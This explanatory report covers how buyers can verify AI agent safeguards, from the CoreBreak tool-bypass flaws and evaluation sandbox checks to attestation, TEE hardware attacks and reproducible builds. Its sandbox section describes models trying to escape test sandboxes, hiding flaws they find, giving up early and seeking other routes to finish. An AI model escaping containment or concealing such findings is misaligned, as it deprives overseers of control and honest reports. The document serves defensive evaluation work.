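In August 2026, Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber presented a set of flaws called CoreBreak at the security conference Black Hat. The flaws let agent products from AWS, Google and Vercel run tools that the model had never requested. Each is listed in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities, and most have a published severity score.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user run a harness's tools while bypassing the model "and associated security controls". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) scores the flaw 8.6. Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit, which Saboo and Dong used for their returns agent. An attacker able to alter an agent's session history could forge the confirmation that lets a tool run, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists the version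 in which Google fixed the kit. The two Vercel flaws, in adapters that connect agents to coding tools, let untrusted code in the sandbox use tools outside it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute.

| Product | Severity | What an attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | 8.6, high | A login for the harness | On AWS's servers, by July 31, 2026 |
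| Google Agent Development Kit | 9.3, critical | A way to alter the session history | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel adapter, CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3, medium | Untrusted code in the sandbox, on Linux, during a session with outside tools | Version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel adapter, CVE-2026-64651 | Medium | Largely the same | Version 1.0.28 |

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the products, because Google scored its own flaw, GitHub scored one of Vercel's, and NVD had not added its own assessment of either. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* stresses that the risk also depends on how a customer has set up the product. It found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

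CoreBreak is a strong argument against relying on the model to enforce a safeguard. Refusal training, a system prompt and a filter on the model's input all do nothing if the product runs a tool without calling the model. A tester could have recorded 100,000 correct refusals from an affected product without finding the flaw. Replacing the model with a script might also have missed it, because the script takes the model's place in the product. Testers therefore need to find out how the harness establishes that a tool call came from the model, then send a harmless call from elsewhere and check that the harness rejects it.

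Redpanda, which sells an enforcement layer for agents, argues in *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) that a check at the tool still works when an attacker bypasses the model. That holds for the purchasing agent's gateway, which would reject a $12,000 payment to an unapproved payee no matter who wrote the request. But the gateway would allow a $9,000 payment that neither the model nor any employee had requested, so the product also needs to verify where a request came from. Vercel's fix for the first adapter does this by requiring a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input of a request it observed from the model.

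AWS notes that the damage was limited to the tools on each harness. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to undiscovered flaws by giving each agent few tools.

Many companies require a person to approve important actions and keep the approvals as audit evidence, which the Google flaw also weakens. Before version 2.5.0, Google's kit did not check that the approved action matched the original request. As trackr.live points out, an approval record from that period cannot show by itself that the action a person saw was the action that ran. If the purchasing agent lets a finance administrator approve large payments, the tester should approve one payment and then try to use that approval for a different amount or payee.

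AWS's customers had nothing to install, but they also have no version number to show an auditor. trackr.live suggests that they send a harmless request that a repaired harness should reject, keep the response, confirm from the records that no tool ran, and repeat this every quarter. It also recommends searching the logs for tool runs without an earlier model call in the same turn. This search must first be tested on records that contain a known tool run, because a search for the wrong event name would return nothing every day, just as a correct search would on a system without problems.

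AWS's repair covers only its managed harness. Customers who run their own agent code on AWS's underlying service get "no server-side protection" against such requests, according to AWS's documentation. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* likewise makes developers responsible for keeping untrusted content out of an agent's history. A vendor that builds on the underlying service or Strands Agents may still be exposed to CoreBreak, even if it tells customers that "AWS has fixed it."

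### Checking a sandbox before each run

A safeguard that passed its tests last month may have the wrong settings today. After Irregular's supposedly offline tests turned out to have internet access, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of checks.

By default, each cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. The partner should verify this configuration before every evaluation. A single check at the start of a contract would not be enough, as OpenAI found when it rebuilt its package server.

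Anthropic also wants the model under test to probe the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the exercise, and the sandbox has no internet access while it runs. Ideally, the sandbox sits inside a second one, so that a model that escapes reaches only the outer sandbox.

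Anthropic recommends testing the enforcement layer at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose a model escapes once in 1,000 runs. Ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of at least one escape.

Having a capable model attack the sandbox might reveal flaws that a simple connection test would miss, such as the one in OpenAI's package server. But the model may refuse to attack or give up early, so the tester should count only genuine attempts. It may also find a flaw and not report it, so the supervisors need their own record of network traffic. Even if the sandbox holds, the tester has to repeat the test when a more capable model arrives.

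Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot reach their target often look for another way to finish. It asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If the sandbox turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and should alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves the agreed scope.

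These checks are useful even to a company that runs its own sandboxes. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

The owner of the purchasing agent can do something similar with little effort. After each release, and perhaps every morning, a script requests a $12,000 payment to an unapproved test account and a $1 payment to an approved one. The ledger should show only the $1 payment. This would catch a rule engine that someone had left in log-only mode the evening before.

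### Reading a penetration test report

Most buyers won't run all of these tests themselves. They will receive a report on a penetration test, in which a security firm tries to defeat the product's protections with the vendor's permission. A good report is evidence that the testers tried specific attacks on one version of the product and found the listed flaws. It supports broader conclusions only as far as the test's scope, its duration and the testers' access allow.

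The test report's scope section shows what the testers were allowed to attack. If it covers only the web application, they may not have tested the gateway, the payment service or the bank credential. A "penetration test" of an AI product may also consist mainly of jailbreak prompts, which test the model's refusals. For the purchasing agent, the buyer should look for evidence that the testers sent payment requests without the model, tried each route in the inventory and shut down the gateway. The report should give the product version and settings, so that the buyer can compare them with those of its own account.

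The number of days testers worked is easier to judge alongside the access they had. Testers with no documents may spend most of a week learning how a product works. With source code, settings and an account of each type, they could spend that week testing the gateway. "No critical findings" after three days of testing from outside is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result after three weeks with the code. A buyer can learn more from the list of what the testers ran out of time to try than from the summary.

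A report that lists serious flaws is often better evidence than one that lists none, if the same testers later checked the repairs. A patch can fix a flaw only partly or create a new one. The training organization SANS describes a study in which two AI models wrote 6,080 patches for six known vulnerabilities. More than half of the patches were defective, including some that introduced a new flaw. Vendors also withdraw fixes, as AWS did with its first repair of the AgentCore sandbox. The retest should come after the final fix and include variations on the original attack.

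The vendor usually pays for the test, chooses the firm and agrees the scope, so it can choose what buyers see. A vendor that commissioned three tests could hand over only the most flattering one. The findings in that report may still be accurate, since a security firm has a reputation to protect. Buyers should ask for every test from the past two years and for permission to confirm with the testing firm that the reports are complete. Several customers of the same vendor could also share the cost of a test whose scope they set themselves.

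### What zero failures can prove

Some reports give a count, such as "3,000 attacks, none successful". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 attempts the limit is about 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 successes in a million similar attempts.

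| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes this allows per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero. One success in 3,000 attempts would raise the limit only slightly, to about 0.16%, but would disprove a claim that the agent "cannot" make the payment.

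Vendors sometimes publish a failure rate without saying how many trials it is based on. Redpanda, which sells the product it tested, ran 3,621 trials with four models. It reports that agents guarded only by prompt rules failed 57.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for agents behind its product. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the product failed in 0.0% of trials, but the company's post does not say how many trials used that model. If it was 300, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. The gap between 57.6% and 0.2% is good evidence that the product helped against these attacks, but the 0.2% does not predict how often other attackers would succeed.

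Like the earlier calculation for 200 blocks, the formula assumes independent attempts. Even randomly varied requests can miss a fault that a person would spot immediately. The refund gateway in Saboo and Dong's demonstration accepts any amount that contains the characters "149.00". Only nine of the 985,099 whole-cent amounts from $149.01 to $9,999.99 get past this rule (1149.00, 2149.00 and so on up to 9149.00). A tester who tried 3,000 of these amounts at random would have less than a 3% chance of finding one. Someone who had read the code would succeed on the first attempt and every time after that.

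A bound calculated from random tests therefore does not apply to an attacker who adapts. Defenses that did well against fixed sets of attacks have generally done much worse against testers who could study them and adjust. The zero-failure bound is still useful for accidents, such as a model misreading ordinary invoices, as long as the test invoices resemble the real ones. For deliberate attacks, a report should instead describe how many skilled people tried to break the defense, for how long, what they knew about it and whether they could change their approach after each failure.

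### Bug bounties

A penetration test covers the product as it was on the test dates, and the vendor may release a new version the following week. A bug bounty continues after the test ends. The vendor promises to pay outsiders who find and report flaws, and publishes rules on what they may attack.

As with a penetration test, the value of the evidence depends on the scope. A company may run one program for reports of security flaws and another for reports of harmful model output, and both could reject a report that the payment gateway relies on a label written by the model. Outsiders also need a system to attack, such as a public test copy of the purchasing agent connected to an imitation bank, where they could try forbidden payments without risk to any customer.

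A bug bounty program may receive few reports simply because few people are looking. A reward as small as the gift card AWS sent BeyondTrust's researcher gives skilled people little reason to spend weeks on a product. Buyers can ask how many researchers took part in the past year, how many valid reports they sent, what the largest payment was and how long fixes took.

A vendor could offer a prize for breaking a specific limit, for example $50,000 to the first person who gets $10,001 to an unapproved payee in the test copy. If many people try and nobody succeeds, that is better evidence that the limit holds than a general bounty program with no reports. However, an attacker who expects to steal more than $50,000 by keeping a flaw secret has reason not to claim the prize.

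Outsiders also report flaws without a bounty. Ivgi and Ingber told the vendors about CoreBreak privately, and all three had released fixes before the talk in August. A vendor that has published no flaws may have had less scrutiny or may fix its flaws without announcing them, so published flaws like these are not a reason to choose that vendor instead. A vendor should add every bypass, whoever finds it, to the scripted requests it sends to the gateway after each release, so that it notices if a later change makes the bypass work again.

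## Proving which code ran with remote attestation

Direct tests show how the gateway behaved in a test account at the time. They can't show a customer which program will check a payment next month, because that program runs on the vendor's server. Remote attestation provides some evidence of which program is used. The server's hardware or cloud platform signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and the customer can check the signature from anywhere.

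The program has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator can't read or change what happens inside. AWS calls its version Nitro Enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

### From a program to a signed statement

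*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a public program f, which takes a public input x and a secret s and produces a response r = f(x, s).

1. The operator loads f into the TEE, and the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement m. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing one character of the program gives a different m.
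2. The operator passes in the secret s, such as a private prompt or a password. The platform has already taken the measurement, so s has no effect on m.
3. The program processes x and produces r.
4. The program computes a second hash, the commitment d = Hash(x, r), and passes it to the platform.
5. The platform signs a document that contains m and d, using a key that the operator cannot read.

The user receives r and the signed document, and makes three checks:

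- The signature leads back, through a chain of certificates, to a key that the platform's maker has published.
- The measurement in the document equals the one the user expects for f.
- The hash of the x the user sent and the r the user received equals d.

If users skipped the signature check, the operator could forge the document. If they didn't check the measurement, a different program could have produced the response. Without the commitment, the operator could attach a genuine document to a different response.

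The platform does not check what d represents, and would sign the hash of any text that the program supplied. A user can rely on d only because f is public and its code computes d from the response that the guardrail has checked. Somebody therefore has to read f, because attestation will not detect a mistake in it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, likewise explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. For example, an attested copy of Saboo and Dong's refund gateway would pass all three checks and still approve a refund of 9149.00.

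### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, wanted to expose developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip or misconfigure it. Sahara AI's web page for the project, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the fictional example of a financial assistant that promises "fact-checked responses". A user who sees only the chat cannot tell that the developer has turned the fact checker off and told the model to promote one company's stock.

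In this system, f is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the secret s is the developer's private agent. The wrapper runs a small server inside the TEE, and the agent can reach its language model only through this server. The guardrail therefore receives the inputs, tool calls and outputs. A user doesn't need to see the developer's prompts to verify that the guardrail ran.

The researchers built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 as the model. As guardrails, they tried Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

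They then modified a line of the guardrail's code, which changed the measurement in all 10 trials. Altering a random byte of the signed document made the signature invalid in all 100 trials, and altering the response broke the match with d in all 100. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so these results show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly. They did not report an attack on the wrapper itself, in which an agent tries to get a response signed without the guardrail, though this would have been more informative.

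The TEE slowed the agent noticeably, mainly because of encryption and the extra network steps.

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Reply, with safety test questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Reply, with factual test questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Creating the signed document | – | 98 ms | – |
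| User's verification | – | 5 ms | – |

Response times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 comparison server. That ratio overstates the cost of attestation because the comparison server was very small. Nitro Enclaves need a larger machine because they keep the whole runtime in memory, including a Linux kernel. Running continuously, the two servers would cost about $140 and $8 a month.

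### What a valid proof leaves open

A guardrail can run as promised and still miss much of the unsafe content it is meant to catch. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The roughly 46% of unsafe messages it missed would each still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. The researchers warn developers not to advertise that proof as proof of safety.

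Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can run a private copy and adjust the agent's prompt until misleading answers get through. A fixed payment limit doesn't have this problem. If the code is correct, reading the rule "no more than $10,000 to an unapproved account" doesn't help an attacker get a $12,000 payment past it.

The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service, and acted on the reply. The measurement covers the code that makes this call, but not the guardrail model's weights. If the service switched to a compressed copy or another model, m would stay the same. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached OpenRouter, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model. Earlier tests of model substitution found that such a switch is hard to detect. Running the classifier inside the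 TEE would solve this, but would require a much larger machine.

The private agent is outside the measurement too, since the developer loads it afterwards. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. In the researchers' demonstration, a small program in the enclave obtains a signature for whatever text the agent submits. That text normally passes through the guardrail first, but an agent with command access could submit text without passing it through the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other material that cannot execute. This would not work for developers who also need to keep their code secret.

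The demonstration also leaves x out of the commitment, so d = Hash(r). A signed "Yes, that account is approved" would then be valid as an answer to a question about any account. Users also need to compute the hash themselves from the text they saw, because the agent's description of the signed document is ordinary model output and has no value as evidence. In the paper's sample conversation, the agent tells the user that the document contains "the exact response above", but the displayed advice begins "You should not put the entire" and the signed version begins "Do not put the whole". The researchers may only have condensed the example, but a real user whose hashes didn't match should reject the proof.

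Finally, each proof covers only one response. In the demonstration, users get the full document by typing a command in the chat, so a developer could run a second copy of the agent without the guardrail and use it to answer everyone who doesn't request the document. Users can prevent this only by demanding a proof with every response and discarding any response without one. Software could do this automatically, since each check takes 5 milliseconds.

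### Attacks on the hardware

All three checks depend on the platform keeping its signing key secret and measuring programs accurately. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users of AMD's technology must still trust AMD, its firmware, and the cryptography, and must trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware physically. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that such attacks are cheap.

The attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. In 2025, the Belgian university KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, a device for servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended interposer attacks to the newer DDR5. The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines, which let them sign false reports without any TEE. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation for graphics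 processors while running the work unprotected. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) interfered with memory instead of only reading it. Their interposer board drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one, so their machine passed attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

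| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | A device costing under €50 and limited physical access | Extracted protected data |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Equipment costing under $1,000, physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted keys and signed false attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts, one brief visit and control of the server's software | Forged a measurement on Intel TDX |

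A vendor able to mount either of the last two attacks could produce a valid proof for a guardrail it never ran, and the customer's checks would all succeed.

Intel and AMD do not consider TEE.fail a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. A software update would not be enough anyway, because the processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, which lets an observer recognize repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that changing this requires a new memory encryption engine in the processor.

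The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings. It helps much less in checking a vendor's claims, because a vendor that owns its servers can open them at any time. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centers are better protected. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a TEE is in a secure cloud, or accept only particular processors at known locations. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues warn of data-center insiders, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law.

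Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious cloud operator forge valid reports on AMD SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software to extract a root attestation secret from an older AMD server chip. A buyer should therefore ask which processor and firmware the vendor uses, and whether known attacks affect them.

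A genuine attestation can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into encrypted connections that include an attestation. An attacker can divert such a connection so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A diverted connection could expose the purchasing agent's invoices or bank details even if the attested program had no flaws.

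With Nitro Enclaves, AWS both signs the attestation and runs the data center. The attestation is useful for checking a vendor that rents servers from AWS. But if the claim being checked is AWS's own, the attestation is just another statement from AWS.

### Other kinds of proof

#### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to prove that a model passed a particular test. The auditor sends the TEE encrypted test questions and the model's provider sends it encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a document linking the model, the test and the score, which goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in a TEE, each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. A provider can also prove that a compressed model came from a particular original.

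Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because Nitro Enclaves could not use graphics processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much to run as the graphics processor setup, because the lack of a graphics processor multiplied the cost by about 22 and the enclave roughly doubled it again. They expect graphics processors that support trusted execution environments to cut the overhead to as little as 5 times, but they have not built that version.

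An attested score suits a behavioral safeguard better than it suits a hard limit. In the prototype's toxicity test, for example, the model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases. The audit also has to run again for each new model, but Jin and colleagues' wrapper can keep the same guardrail when the developer changes the agent.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it doesn't reveal the private data used in the computation. A vendor could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model without publishing the weights. The proof doesn't need a TEE, so an interposer wouldn't help an attacker forge it.

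The obstacle is the extra computation that proofs require, which has fallen quickly. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) covers two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkPyTorch. zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 0.4 seconds per token. zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for each parameter, though part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor. Unlike zkLLM, Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, which includes zero knowledge, takes a similar amount of time per parameter.

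*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to generate a proof. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds. The two systems with a reported comparison were between 24 and about 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof. At these rates, proving a 500-token exchange would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes.

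*Beyond Training* (2026) studied four vendors and found that none offered such proofs. It rates the technique as "Requires R&D" because the overhead is far too high for commercial use with the largest models. That still seems right for proving every answer, but an auditor could already ask for proofs of a few selected answers from a mid-sized model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method. The paper measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a run of Llama 2 7B, while its own method needed only milliseconds. But the faster method's guarantee depends on assumptions about how well different models can be told apart, and its proofs are larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB.

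For the purchasing agent, proving that the advertised model wrote a tool call would help little, because the limit should hold whatever the model writes. The vendor could instead prove that it evaluated the payment rule correctly. This should require far less computation, because the rule compares a few values while a model performs billions of operations. But the proof would not show that the payment service enforced the result.

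#### Inference receipts

A receipt is a record that a customer can keep and later show to an auditor. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for receipts from AI models running in TEEs. Tsyrulnikov, who works for Cyntrisec, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The July 5, 2026 version is a work in progress, so a vendor that claims to "comply with the IETF standard" for receipts is overstating the proposal's status.

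Jin and colleagues' system requests a fresh signature from the platform for each response. Under the draft, the program in the TEE creates its own signing key, and the platform usually attests to this key once, when the program starts. The program then signs a receipt for each request. A buyer has to check both the receipt and the platform's document, and confirm that the document contains the key that signed the receipt, because otherwise anyone could have created the key.

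The draft is unusually explicit about which parts of a receipt a buyer can verify.

| Content of the receipt | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Recompute them from saved copies |
| Hash of the model's files | Compare it with a known value, though this doesn't prove that the program loaded those files |
| Measurements of the program | Compare them with the platform's signed document |
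| Time, policy version and "production" label | Treat them as the program's own statements |

A buyer should send a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request and check that it appears in the receipt. This stops the vendor from presenting an old receipt as new. An auditor who arrives months later did not choose the nonce, so cannot use it to establish when the request ran. The draft also provides no way to detect receipts the vendor withheld, and it does not cover the graphics processor that a large model would normally run on.

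The format records one request to one model, so it doesn't fit a payment gateway. A log of tool calls appears only among the ideas for future versions. The purchasing agent's vendor could supply receipts for every model call without providing evidence of which payments its gateway allowed.

### Attesting the payment gateway

The gateway is better suited to attestation than a trained guardrail because it is a small program with a fixed rule and needs no GPU or outside classifier. The model can stay outside the TEE because the gateway treats all of the model's output as untrusted input.

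The program f would contain the gateway and the payment service. Its input x is the requested payment, its secret s is the bank credential, and its response r is either the order sent to the bank or a refusal. Schnabl and colleagues' method for loading a model can protect the credential too. The enclave creates an encryption key and attests to it, and the buyer's finance department checks the measurement before encrypting the credential with that key. Only the attested program can then read the credential. If the bank accepts no other credential, and no employee can pay by hand, every payment from the account must go through this program.

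The settings need as much care as the code. If the program loads its rule after the platform has measured it, a limit of $10,000 and a limit of $10 million give the same m, as does a rule engine in log-only mode. The vendor can build the limit and the mode into the measured program. The list of approved accounts changes too often for that, so the program should include it in the commitment. If c stands for all the settings loaded after the measurement, the commitment becomes

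d = Hash(x, c, r).

The buyer can then check that each decision used the list that its finance department had approved.

The 30-day total is harder to protect. Nitro Enclaves have no permanent storage, so the program would have to keep the total somewhere else. Even if the total were encrypted, the operator could restore last week's copy, which shows no payments to the supplier. The program could prevent this by getting the account's recent payments from the bank before each decision and blocking the payment if the bank doesn't respond.

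Missing proofs are less of a problem for payments than for chat, because the buyer can compare the signed documents with the bank statement, just as it can with the gateway's log. Each payment should have a document with the same account, amount and payment reference. The reference stops the vendor from using one document for two $9,000 payments to the same account. If a payment has no document, either it bypassed the attested program or the vendor lost the record, and both need an explanation. The buyer should run this comparison daily.

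At the prices Jin and colleagues paid, the server would cost about $140 a month, and a delay of a tenth of a second per signature would hardly matter for a bank payment. The buyer should also ask who owns the server and who can open it. If the vendor rents it from a large cloud company, forging a proof would take an insider at the data center or a flaw that software can exploit. If the vendor keeps it in its own office, attestation is weak evidence against deliberate fraud, though it would still catch an honest mistake, such as an engineer deploying last year's version of the gateway.

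The buyer should also test its checking software on cases it should reject. The vendor can run a copy of the gateway with one line changed. The buyer can submit yesterday's document with today's payment, and a genuine document with one digit of the amount altered.

Even a working checker needs a trustworthy value of m to compare with. If the vendor supplies that value, a match shows only that the server runs the program the vendor chose. To connect that program to source code that someone has read, the buyer needs a reproducible build.

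## Matching attested code to published code

Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a customer who receives only the expected hash of a secret program can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running. For the purchasing agent's buyer, five links connect the payment gateway's measurement m to source code that someone has read.

| Link | What it establishes | What can happen without it |
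|---|---|---|
| Source review | The code enforces the limit | The buyer has proof that an unread program ran |
| Reproducible build | This source code produces the program with measurement m | The vendor publishes harmless source code and runs something else |
| Transparency log | Every customer sees the same list of releases | The vendor gives one customer a weaker program and a value of m to match |
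| Attestation | The machine loaded the program with measurement m | The vendor lists one program and runs another |
| Customer's own check | The customer's software refuses any other program | The evidence exists, but nobody acts on it |

### Rebuilding the program from its source

A build turns source code into a program that a machine can run. It is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, compiler and settings gets the same program, bit for bit. If the gateway's build is reproducible, a consultant working for the buyer can read the source code, build it, compute the program's hash and compare it with m. The build has to match bit for bit because a program that merely behaves the same would have a different hash.

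Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons, such as the build time or folder name recorded in the finished program. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 projects that run in TEEs. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference to compare with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and got a matching measurement for seven by following the public documentation, and for three more with the developers' help. The remaining 105 projects, or 91%, were not reproducible. Most of the sample used Intel's older SGX technology and about a quarter came from universities, so the figure is not an estimate for AI vendors. But even among the 84 non-academic projects, only 10 were reproducible.

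Most of the causes that the researchers could identify were mundane. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, matched only after its developers revealed the name of their build folder. The developers of Gramine, a tool for running ordinary software in SGX, had documented one version of Linux and built the official release on another. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. But a buyer can't distinguish an innocent mismatch from a hidden change, so the link between attested and published code is missing until the vendor explains the difference.

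Better documentation would solve many of these problems, and so would build tools that lock every component to an exact version. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. Ten of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they neither prioritized nor considered reproducibility. The gateway's vendor would have to make it a priority, because AWS's standard process for building Nitro Enclaves is generally not reproducible, according to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026).

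To rebuild the program, the buyer's consultant needs the full set of build tools, an identical environment and about as much computing power as the original build, as *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes. That is a small burden for a payment gateway but a large one for a whole operating system. Alternatively, the vendor can provide an *attestable build* by building the program inside a TEE that signs the hashes of the source code and the result. The buyer then checks a signature instead of rebuilding the program. *Kettle* (2026), which presents such a system, acknowledges that the buyer can skip the rebuild only by trusting the hardware. Anyone able to forge attestations could also forge the build record.

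### Recording every release in a public log

Suppose the vendor publishes honest source code and runs the matching gateway for 99 customers. It runs a gateway with no limit for the hundredth customer and gives them that gateway's measurement as m. Every check will succeed unless that customer rebuilds the program from the published source. A transparency log makes the substitution visible, because customers' software accepts a release only after the vendor has added its measurement to a public list, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

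Such a log usually combines all its entries into a single hash, the root. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can check that the current log only adds entries to the old one. The operator might still show different entries to different people, but customers can detect this by comparing roots. An independent operator also has less reason to try it.

A log records bad releases as readily as good ones. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the usual test as

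accept program B if its attestation is valid and m(B) ∈ L,

where m(B) is the program's measurement and L is the log. They then built a small model of a photo-processing service with two logged programs. Both passed the test and returned identical images for all 27 photographs. But one of them also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers reconstructed a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

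The researchers put both programs in the log themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any real service does this, but it does show that neither the log nor the output would reveal the second program. Somebody therefore has to read each logged release, and the purchasing agent's buyer should accept only measurements that its own reviewer has approved, not everything in the vendor's log.

### How Apple, Google and Meta built the chain

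Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run AI models on servers for tasks that are too demanding for a phone. They are designed to guarantee privacy, so that the company can't read or keep what the user sends. They don't guarantee that the model will refuse a request or that a limit on its actions will hold. But their designers, like the gateway's vendor, had to prove to an outsider which program handles a request.

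Apple gives outsiders the most to inspect. It records the measurements of all code on its servers in a public log, and a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can use the tools described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to download these images, run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, modify it and check the log's consistency. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

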